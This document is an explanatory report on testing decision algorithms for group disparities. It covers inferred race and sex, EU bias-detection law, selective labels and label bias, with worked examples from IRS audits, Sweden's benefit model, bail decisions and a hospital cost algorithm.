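A lender's records might show addresses and decisions, while the census shows addresses and race, but neither source links race to a decision. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that the gap between groups generally cannot be determined from two such datasets, however large. It can be determined only if the shared information perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, or if the tester makes a strong assumption, such as that the lender treats neighbours alike.

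The tester can still calculate the range of possible gaps. If a share p of an area's applicants belong to group A and the lender approves a share y, the share who are both in group A and approved must lie between

max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y)

In the third row of the table, 70 applicants in the richer area belong to group A, and the lender approves 77 people there. At most 30 of those approved can be from group B, so between 47 and 70 are from group A. In the poorer area, the lender approves 23 people, of whom between 0 and 23 could be from group A. In total, the lender approves between 47 and 93 of the 100 applicants from group A. It approves 100 people altogether, so between 7 and 53 of them are from group B. The true gap could therefore be between −6 and 86 points, and the data do not show which group is approved more often.

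More segregated areas would narrow the range. If group A made up 95% of applicants in the richer area and 5% in the poorer one, and each area's approval rate stayed the same, the gap would have to be between 44 and 64 points. Kallus and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The ranges were quite wide for mortgage approvals, where they used applicants' location and income to predict race, but narrow for doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where they had genetic data that predicted race very well.

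Including sampling error would make these ranges wider. Still, a range that excludes zero is strong evidence of a disparity because it requires no assumption about how the lender treats neighbours. A range like −6 to 86 is also useful, mainly as a warning against relying on a single figure.

An organisation testing its own model may be able to avoid this problem. If it has all the model's inputs for a separate set of people who have stated their group, it can run the model on them and compare the decisions across groups. But these people may differ from its actual applicants. Fabris and colleagues deal with this using quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates what share of a set of people belongs to each group, without needing to classify each person correctly.

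One simple quantification method corrects for a classifier's known errors. Suppose that a classifier guesses applicants' sex from their files, and that among people whose sex is known it labels 80% of women and 10% of men as women. If it labels 38% of approved applicants as women, the true share w satisfies

0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.38

so 40% of approved applicants are women. If it labels 55.5% of rejected applicants as women, the true share is 65%. With 600 approved and 400 rejected applicants, the approval rates are 240 out of 500 for women and 360 out of 500 for men, a gap of 24 points. Counting the classifier's labels without the correction would have given a gap of 17 points. The correction works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates among the applicants as among the people whose sex is known. Because those rates may differ between approved and rejected applicants, Fabris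 and colleagues handle the two sets separately.

They tested several quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, including differences between the two populations, and found them more accurate than either method Chen and colleagues studied. Two of the quantification methods measured the gap precisely even though they were poor at identifying any individual's group. This helps an organisation that wants to measure a disparity without learning, or letting its staff learn, who belongs to which group.

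### LinkedIn's encrypted system

LinkedIn uses BISG to test its ranking systems for racial disparities, but it does not assign any member to a single race or store its estimates. The work is divided between a testing team, which handles the data on race, and the product team responsible for the system under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The testing team deliberately falsifies some of the survey answers, a technique called randomised response. It keeps each answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. LinkedIn sets ε to 4.5, so it keeps 94.7% of answers. Anyone who later discovered a member's recorded answer could not be certain that it was true.
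2. The team combines these answers with BISG estimates. It slightly lowers probabilities above 0.825 by a random amount, because a near-certain value might reveal that a member had answered the survey.
3. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The encryption gives the same result whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without showing each other the IDs. They then delete the IDs.
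4. The product team encrypts the system's results with additive homomorphic encryption, which allows the testing team to add them up and multiply them by known numbers without reading them. The testing team weights each result by the member's group probabilities and sums them.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates an average for each group.

LinkedIn checked the encrypted arithmetic by running its most complicated measure on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The results were correct to within 0.0003. But the artificial members' race was unrelated to their outcomes, so this check could not reveal the errors that Chen and colleagues describe. LinkedIn also compared BISG with the survey answers. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Dropping location made them slightly more accurate overall but less accurate for smaller groups, so LinkedIn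 kept the standard version. The comparison covers only the people who answered the survey.

LinkedIn has published results for two systems. One ranks members, and LinkedIn found no significant sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members appeared too high or too low in the top six places. The other recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly between six racial and ethnic groups.

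These results are weak evidence of equal treatment. Many members have probabilities spread across several groups, which pulls the measured gaps towards zero. LinkedIn's confidence intervals do not account for error in the BISG estimates. LinkedIn counts a disparity as significant only when two groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. If the two estimates are equally precise, this requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary test of the difference would. The tests also left out members in some states because of local privacy laws. In the recommendation test, every group's score was less than 80% of the average for the full test data, which suggests the members included were unusual.

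The system shows that a large company can measure disparities without keeping a permanent record of its members' race. However, testing and debugging the two-team procedure cost at least ten times as much as for an ordinary one.

Airbnb and Meta have built related systems. Airbnb measures how often hosts accept bookings from guests of different estimated races. Outside partners estimate the guests' race and do some of the computation. Meta uses BISG to measure differences in the delivery of adverts. It adds random noise to the combined results, whereas LinkedIn adds noise to individual survey answers.

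### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 9(2)(g) makes an exception where another law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act was such a law, but it covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name.

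In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers, which are organisations that use AI systems, and extends to systems that are not high-risk. A bank or benefit office that bought its software can therefore rely on it. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

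- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
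- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

For deployers, and for providers of other systems, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. An organisation must still meet the GDPR's other requirements. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to use an outside auditor. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably needs the same legal basis as asking for it, because an estimate can also reveal sensitive information about a person.

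In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended restricting such processing to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The GDPR itself may soon change. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a separate package that would weaken data protection and make more personal data available for training AI, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

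### Whether to collect or infer the data at all

The main argument for having data on group membership is that an organisation cannot tell whether its system treats racial groups differently if it knows nobody's race. The European Union accepted this argument when it described bias detection as a substantial public interest. It gave the example of software that scores applications for public permits, which can exclude some groups from public services.

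Critics worry that a list of people's race or health conditions could leak, or that a later manager could use it to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues, who favour measurement, accept that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect, and that the risk grows as an organisation holds more data and keeps it longer.

Inferring people's groups avoids asking them an intrusive question, but it takes away their choice about whether to answer. Fabris and colleagues, who also favour measurement, acknowledge that assigning people to groups from outside can be harmful, that the methods can reinforce stereotypes, and that fixed categories exclude people who do not fit them. For example, the 1997 US federal standard behind BISG's categories had no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision added one, which federal agencies have until March 2029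 to adopt. In Europe, the categories that matter vary by country and may include Roma descent, religion or migration history, so there is no standard set of groups to estimate.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an organisation can measure a disparity without creating a dangerous list of who belongs to which group. Quantification and LinkedIn's encryption suggest that it often can. But both teams in LinkedIn's procedure work for LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

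Where the law permits it, asking a random sample of people which group they belong to is usually better than asking everyone or estimating everyone's group. A few thousand people can be enough to detect a 5-point gap in selection rates. The organisation can keep the answers from the staff who make decisions, and delete the answers after the test. It should follow up with people who don't reply, because those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Even a sample too small to measure the gap precisely can help show whether people with similar surnames and addresses get different decisions depending on their race. Any such difference helps indicate whether a weighted BISG estimate of the gap for everyone else is likely to be too small or too large.

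## When outcomes are known only for some people

A tester who knows everyone's group may still lack the true outcomes needed to calculate error rates. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a benefit agency never learns what it would have found in a claim it didn't investigate. Selective labels are outcomes known only for people who received a certain decision.

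Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 people in each group would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 700 | 500 |
| Approved, defaulted | 35 | 25 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 300 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 165 | 175 |

The lender sees only the first two rows. It knows that it rejected 265 people from group A and 475 from group B, but not how many of them would have repaid.

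Among approved applicants, 4.8% default in both groups, so the lender's loan records show no disparity. Yet the lender approved 87.5% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid and only 62.5% of those in group B. It can see that it approved fewer people from group B overall, but it can't tell whether that group contained more people who would have defaulted.

Leaving out the rejected applicants does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero, because the lender accepted all of them. Similarly, an agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate precision, but not the base rate or the true and false positive rates, which all depend on claims it never examined.

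### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares success rates among the people selected, so it needs only the outcomes an organisation already has. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If an agency finds overpayments in 50% of the claims it investigates from one group and 40% of those from another, it seems to be investigating the second group on weaker evidence.

This reasoning can fail when the groups' risks are distributed differently. In the invented case below, the agency normally investigates every claim with at least a 30% chance of containing an overpayment.

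| | Claims investigated | Overpayments found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, normal rule | 300 at 30% risk, 100 at 70% | 160 | 40% |
| Group B, normal rule | 150 at 30% risk, 150 at 70% | 150 | 50% |
| Group B, harsher rule | The same 300, plus 100 at 10% risk | 160 | 40% |

When the agency applies the normal rule to both groups, the test suggests discrimination against group A. When the agency investigates low-risk claims from group B but not from group A, the success rates match and the test detects no discrimination. This happens because more of group B's claims lie far above the threshold, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality.

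A better comparison uses only the least risky claims that the agency investigated. Under the harsher rule, these have a 30% chance of containing an overpayment in group A and a 10% chance in group B, which reveals the unequal treatment. If software selects the claims, the tester can compare the two groups' claims that scored just above the threshold. A lower success rate for one group suggests that the scores overstate its risk. But few claims may score that close to the threshold, and the comparison does not measure how many people with correct claims the agency investigated.

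### Deciding some cases at random

The lender could estimate how many good applicants it turns away by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it approves one in five of them, it makes about 53 extra loans in group A, of which about 20 are repaid, and 95 in group B, of which about 60 are repaid. Each borrower who repays represents five good applicants the lender would normally reject, so the estimated true positive rates are 700/(700 + 5 × 20) = 87.5% for group A and 500/(500 + 5 × 60) = 62.5% for group B, with margins of error of three or four points.

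This method requires no assumptions about who would repay, as long as the sample is random and staff treat the extra borrowers like any others. But it is expensive, because the random loans produce about 68 defaults, more than the 60 in the lender's normal business. Approving one in 20 would cut the defaults from random loans to about 17 and would still usually reveal such a large gap, since the estimates would typically range from 81% to 96% for group A and from 56% to 70% for group B.

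### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already checks a random sample of tax returns. Between 2010 and 2014, its National Research Program selected roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year through stratified random sampling, and examiners checked nearly every line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these research audits as ground truth and combined them with records of about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,627 ordinary audits.

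The IRS does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, using an extension of BISG. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One was the probability-weighted average described in the previous section. The other was the slope of a regression line:

slope = Cov(Y, b) / Var(b)

where Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 otherwise, and b is the probability that the taxpayer is Black. The slope is the predicted difference in audit rates between someone who is certainly Black and someone who is certainly not.

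The weighted gap is too small if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The slope is too large if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race, and found that both held for taxpayers overall. Without these conditions, ranges like those Kallus and colleagues calculate would not have shown which group the IRS audited more often.

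The weighted method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. The regression gave a ratio of 4.7. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants but 0.31% of other taxpayers. This accounted for about a fifth of the overall gap. About 70% came from differences among claimants, with Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Other ways of dividing the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Software selected most audits of claimants without using race.

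Black claimants might simply have underreported more tax. Ordinary audits could not settle this, because the IRS had chosen whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to estimate how common each level of underreporting was in each group, and then applied Bayes' rule:

P(audit | group, k) = P(k | audit, group) × P(audit | group) / P(k | group)

where k is the amount underreported. Black claimants did tend to underreport larger amounts, but the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

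### How the algorithm's objective shaped the disparity

Elzayn and colleagues then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different rules for choosing 1.45% of them. Some rules targeted only overclaimed refundable credits, while others targeted underreported tax of any kind. For each objective, one rule used the true amounts from the random audits and another used a model's predictions.

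| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

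Changing the objective reverses the disparity. According to government documents, the IRS's main program for selecting these returns targeted people who did not qualify for the credits they claimed. Most such cases involve children who do not meet the rules. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that an unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child, even when helping to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest total underreporting, by contrast, came mainly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

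The objective explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 2 points. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS used to check family relationships more often lacked information about the father for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The evidence for a large disparity is strong, but the explanation is less certain. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the published simulations use a substitute model. The substitute is reasonable because it had largely the same information as the IRS's model and produced a similar disparity. The simulated rates are also less certain because they are based on far fewer returns than the 148 million used for the main finding.

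Looking for total underreporting would make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but in the short term the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants.

### What the IRS changed

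In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told Senator Ron Wyden that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and planned to test two alternative ways of choosing cases.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes a new scoring model that the IRS introduced in 2024 and two machine-learning pilots. The division that handles most audits of the credit started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The first pilot began in August 2024 and looked for doubtful business expenses on claimants' returns. The second, due to start in the 2025 fiscal year, would test a replacement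 for the existing rules on eligibility for credits.

Auditing fewer claimants should shrink the overall racial gap, but it would not necessarily make selection among claimants more equal. If the IRS had cut audits of all claimants by 53%, the rates of 3.00% and 1.04% would have fallen to 1.41% and 0.49%. The gap would have roughly halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

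TIGTA criticised the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS planned to estimate the racial make-up of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed, and it agreed to monitor this every year. But officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. To test that, the IRS would need to know how common noncompliance is in each group, including among people it did not select, and TIGTA found it unclear how the IRS would measure this. The random audits could provide the data.

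The IRS had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents, but details were still missing for many fathers, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) called the changes promising but could not establish whether they would work. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026) reports that audits still fall mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, but that pattern alone does not show whether the racial disparity has persisted.

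### A random sample in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which applications for temporary parental allowance to investigate. The benefit pays parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 5,082 came from the model and 1,047 from a random sample. The agency had refused to release these data, but its supervisory body provided them.

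The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although women in the random sample had made no more mistakes than men. Among people with correct applications, women were also more than 1.7 times as likely as men to face an investigation.

A sample of 1,047 is small, but it would probably have revealed mistakes 1.5 times as common among women as among men. If half of these applicants were women and a fifth had made mistakes, the margin of error for the difference between women and men would be about 5 percentage points. The sample shows little, however, about whether women were overrepresented among the very riskiest cases. The model chose only about 0.5% of the 977,730 applications, and a random sample of 1,047 would contain only about five from the riskiest 0.5%. The pattern among extreme cases can also differ from the average. In the US study, the group with more underreporting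 on average was underrepresented among the most extreme cases.

The Swedish data also show that an outcome test and error rates can suggest opposite biases. The model's precision was 1.2 times as high for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, so an outcome test would suggest that the model was too lenient towards people with a foreign background. But among people with correct applications, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background.

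The agency later designed its own fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of all selections with its share of selections where investigators found a mistake, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. This second step is a loose form of outcome test. Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data and concluded that the model would have passed.

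The agency argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But an investigation can be a burden even when it ends in the applicant's favour. Computer Weekly reports that the agency has since suspended the model, after Sweden's data protection authority began an intervention in June 2025.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

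Courts cannot release defendants at random to see who reoffends. But many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants from the same group. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 commit misconduct, such as missing a court date. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 commit misconduct. The additional 200 releases therefore account for 60 more cases of misconduct, a rate of 30%.

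Neither judge's records show what the remaining 200 defendants would have done. If 30% of them would have committed misconduct, the whole group would have 180 defendants who committed misconduct and 820 who complied. The strict judge released 540 of those 820, or 66%. That share would be 61% if none of the remaining 200 would have committed misconduct, and 79% if all of them would have. The tester can repeat the calculation for another group and compare the results.

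Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied this approach to New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They used differences between judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all white defendants, including those judges had detained. About two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained when they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), they used the same approach to test an algorithm trained on bail data. The algorithm did not use race, but it would have recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

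The method assumes that assignment to judges is close to random, and that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. A judge who also sets stricter conditions might prevent some misconduct, which would distort the comparison. The method must also extrapolate to people whom even the most lenient judge detained, so the results are more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone.

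A benefit agency could do the same if it assigns claims to caseworkers in rotation. But when software applies one fixed threshold to everyone, there are no lenient and strict decisions to compare. The agency may still be able to test the software on outcomes from when people made the decisions.

### Filling in missing outcomes or reporting a range

The lender could instead use a model to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in these predictions affect the estimated gap in repayment rates:

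estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of each group that the lender rejected, and ε is the average error in the predictions for those people. In the loan example, suppose the model predicts that 70% of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, when the true figures are 38% for group A and 63% for group B. The estimated repayment rate for all applicants would be 88.6% in group A and 83.3% in group B, although the true rate is 80% in both. The estimated gap in true positive rates would be 19 points instead of 25.

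Prediction errors can create a false gap even when they are equal for both groups. If the model overestimated repayment rates by 10 points for rejected applicants in both groups, it would create a false gap of about 2 points because the lender rejected more people from group B. To guarantee a true gap of no more than 5 points, Valdrighi and colleagues require the estimated gap and the distortion from prediction errors to each be no more than 2.5 points.

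The lender cannot measure the distortion directly because it never sees the rejected applicants' outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted people, giving more weight to those whose files resemble the files of rejected people. This requires two conditions:

- Among people in the same group with the same information on file, those accepted and those rejected must be equally likely to repay. This fails if a loan officer also relied on something unrecorded, such as an impression from an interview.
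- The lender must have accepted at least some people with each kind of file. A fixed threshold breaks this condition, because the lender never accepts anyone below it.

Valdrighi and colleagues partly address the second problem by using outcomes from all earlier versions of the decision rule. Their algorithm also accepts some extra people to learn about them. In partly simulated tests, it performed about as well as an algorithm given everyone's true outcome. But the more it relies on these extra acceptances, the closer it comes to approving people at random.

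A more cautious option is to report every result consistent with the data. In the loan example, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 73% to 100% in group A and from 51% to 100% in group B. The gap could therefore be almost 49 points in group A's favour or more than 27 in group B's, so the loan records alone don't establish which group has the higher rate. If the lender can justify assuming that between 30% and 70% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap must lie between 1 and 30 points in group A's favour, though this narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption.

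In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a better algorithm than the existing one must exist, whatever the missing outcomes are. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. For some existing algorithms, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes.

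Suppose a lender approves everyone with a certain kind of file, and most of these people default in both groups. Rejecting them would reduce wrong decisions in both groups, regardless of whether the applicants already rejected would have defaulted. If the gap in approval rates also stayed the same or shrank, the new rule would be at least as good on every measure. Finding such a rule could matter in a US employment case, where a practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. The work is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and practical applications are still in development.

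### The cost of random decisions

Random investigation burdens people who have given no reason for suspicion. In the United States, the research audits covered only about one return in 10,000 each year, but each was far more thorough than an ordinary mail audit. Even mail audits can do lasting harm. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) used partly random features of the selection process to study them and found that many people lost the EITC because they did not respond or sent too little evidence. In later years, audited people were less likely than similar unaudited people to claim the credit or file a tax return. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, since someone who fails to reply may still be entitled to the credit.

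An agency can reduce the harm by continuing payments during a random check, limiting requests for documents and helping people respond. It can sometimes review the file without contacting the person, but this will miss anything that only an interview or bank record would reveal.

Random lending raises a different problem, because someone who receives a loan they can't afford can end up in debt with a damaged credit record. The lender can keep the extra loans small or make them only to people just below the threshold, where defaults are likely to be less common. With the second option, it would learn nothing about good applicants further down. But without any random lending, the lender in the loan example turns away 300 good applicants from group B and never learns that they would have repaid. A small random sample is easier to justify when the lender has reason to suspect such a disparity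 and will change its rule if the sample confirms it.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Whether a claim was overpaid doesn't depend on whether anyone investigates it. Repayment, however, depends partly on the terms of the loan. A person who would repay at 5% interest might default at 20%, so a rejected applicant's default on another lender's expensive loan is weak evidence that the original rejection was right. The tester therefore has to specify the decision as well as the outcome, for example whether someone would repay this loan on these terms.

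Sometimes the decision changes outcomes even among the people selected. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, all of whom would be readmitted without extra care. Nurses then visit them all, preventing 50 readmissions in group A but only 20 in group B. Precision calculated from the hospital's records would be 50% for group A and 80% for group B. The model would appear worse for group A only because the extra care helped that group more.

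To test the model itself, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the visits. Withholding effective care for research would be hard to defend, but if the hospital has too few nurses to visit everyone the model flags, it could allocate the visits by lottery. The outcomes of flagged patients who were not selected would then show how accurate the predictions were in each group, and comparing them with the outcomes of patients who received visits would show how much the visits helped each group.

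## When the recorded outcome is wrong or stands for something else

A misleading outcome is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like any other entry in the records. Some recorded outcomes are proxy labels, which stand in for the outcome of interest, such as health spending for health need. A proxy label can mislead a tester even when every figure is accurate. Other labels measure the right thing but contain more errors for one group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. It failed to detect low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

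Li and colleagues call both faults label bias, which they define as a difference between groups in how often the label matches the outcome of interest. A tester can't detect it from the data alone, because it depends on what the organisation wants to know. For example, whether someone earns more than $50,000 is a good label for income but a poor one for skill, since employers have historically paid women less.

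### Health costs in place of health needs

US hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

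The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues measured need separately from cost by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and looking at test results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients on all of these measures.

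| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A tester who treated cost as the true outcome would have seen only the first two rows and found little wrong, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If, for example, the health system spent $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a correct prediction of $8,000 would mean four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. More accurate cost predictions would not remove this difference. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*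 argues that conventional validity checks would also have approved cost as a label.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

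The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) rightly say that the original model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they overstate what a new label achieved by attributing the simulation's whole rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

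The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the true gap in need was larger than the measured gap.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

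A proxy can also lead a tester to choose the worse of two models. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients. Extra inputs generally improve predictions of the proxy, so a tester who compared how well the models predict cost would normally prefer the larger one.

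### Records that miss more cases in one group

Even when a label measures the right thing, it may be more accurate for some groups than for others. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 100 are true cases. In each group, the system flags 80 of the true cases and 90 of the other 900 people. Group A's records are correct. The table shows how three kinds of error in group B's records would change that group's measured rates.

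| Error in group B's records | Recorded cases | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 10% | 47.1% |
| 30% of true cases recorded as negative, at random | 70 | 80% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Half of the cases the system missed never discovered | 90 | 88.9% | 9.9% | 47.1% |
| A third of wrong flags recorded as true cases | 130 | 84.6% | 6.9% | 64.7% |

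In the second row, the records omit 24 true cases that the system flagged and six that it did not. The measured true positive rate stays at 80% because the records omit the same proportion of flagged and unflagged cases. But the 24 flagged people now count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate is (90 + 24)/(900 + 30), or 12.3%. The system appears to treat group B worse even though it treats both groups alike.

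The third row could describe an agency that records every claim it hasn't investigated as correct, so incorrect claims it hasn't investigated get the wrong label. If 10 of the 20 missed cases are never discovered, the measured true positive rate is 80/90. The system appears to work better for group B because half of its misses there aren't counted.

In the last row, investigators trust the system too much and confirm 30 of its 90 wrong flags. This makes the system look more accurate for the people whom investigators wrongly accused. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes similar problems with diagnoses. A model may look inaccurate for a group that doctors have underdiagnosed, or look accurate because it reproduces doctors' past mistakes.

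A tester who knew that group B's records omitted 30% of true cases at random could correct the rates. Dividing the 56 recorded true positives by 0.7 gives 80, so 90 of the 170 flags were wrong. The same correction would be wrong for the other two errors, so the tester needs to know both how common the errors are and how they arose.

### How much label error would overturn a finding

Testers rarely know either of these things. Sensitivity analysis instead asks how much label error it would take to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply it to arrest records, which researchers use to test predictions of reoffending. People who reoffend but avoid arrest appear in these records as if they had not reoffended. If a group contains h such hidden cases, its true rates must lie within these limits:

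(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − h)

TP / (TP + FN + h) ≤ true TPR ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FN + h)

where TP, FP, FN and TN are the recorded counts. The lower limits and upper limits correspond to extreme cases in which the system flagged all of the hidden cases or none of them.

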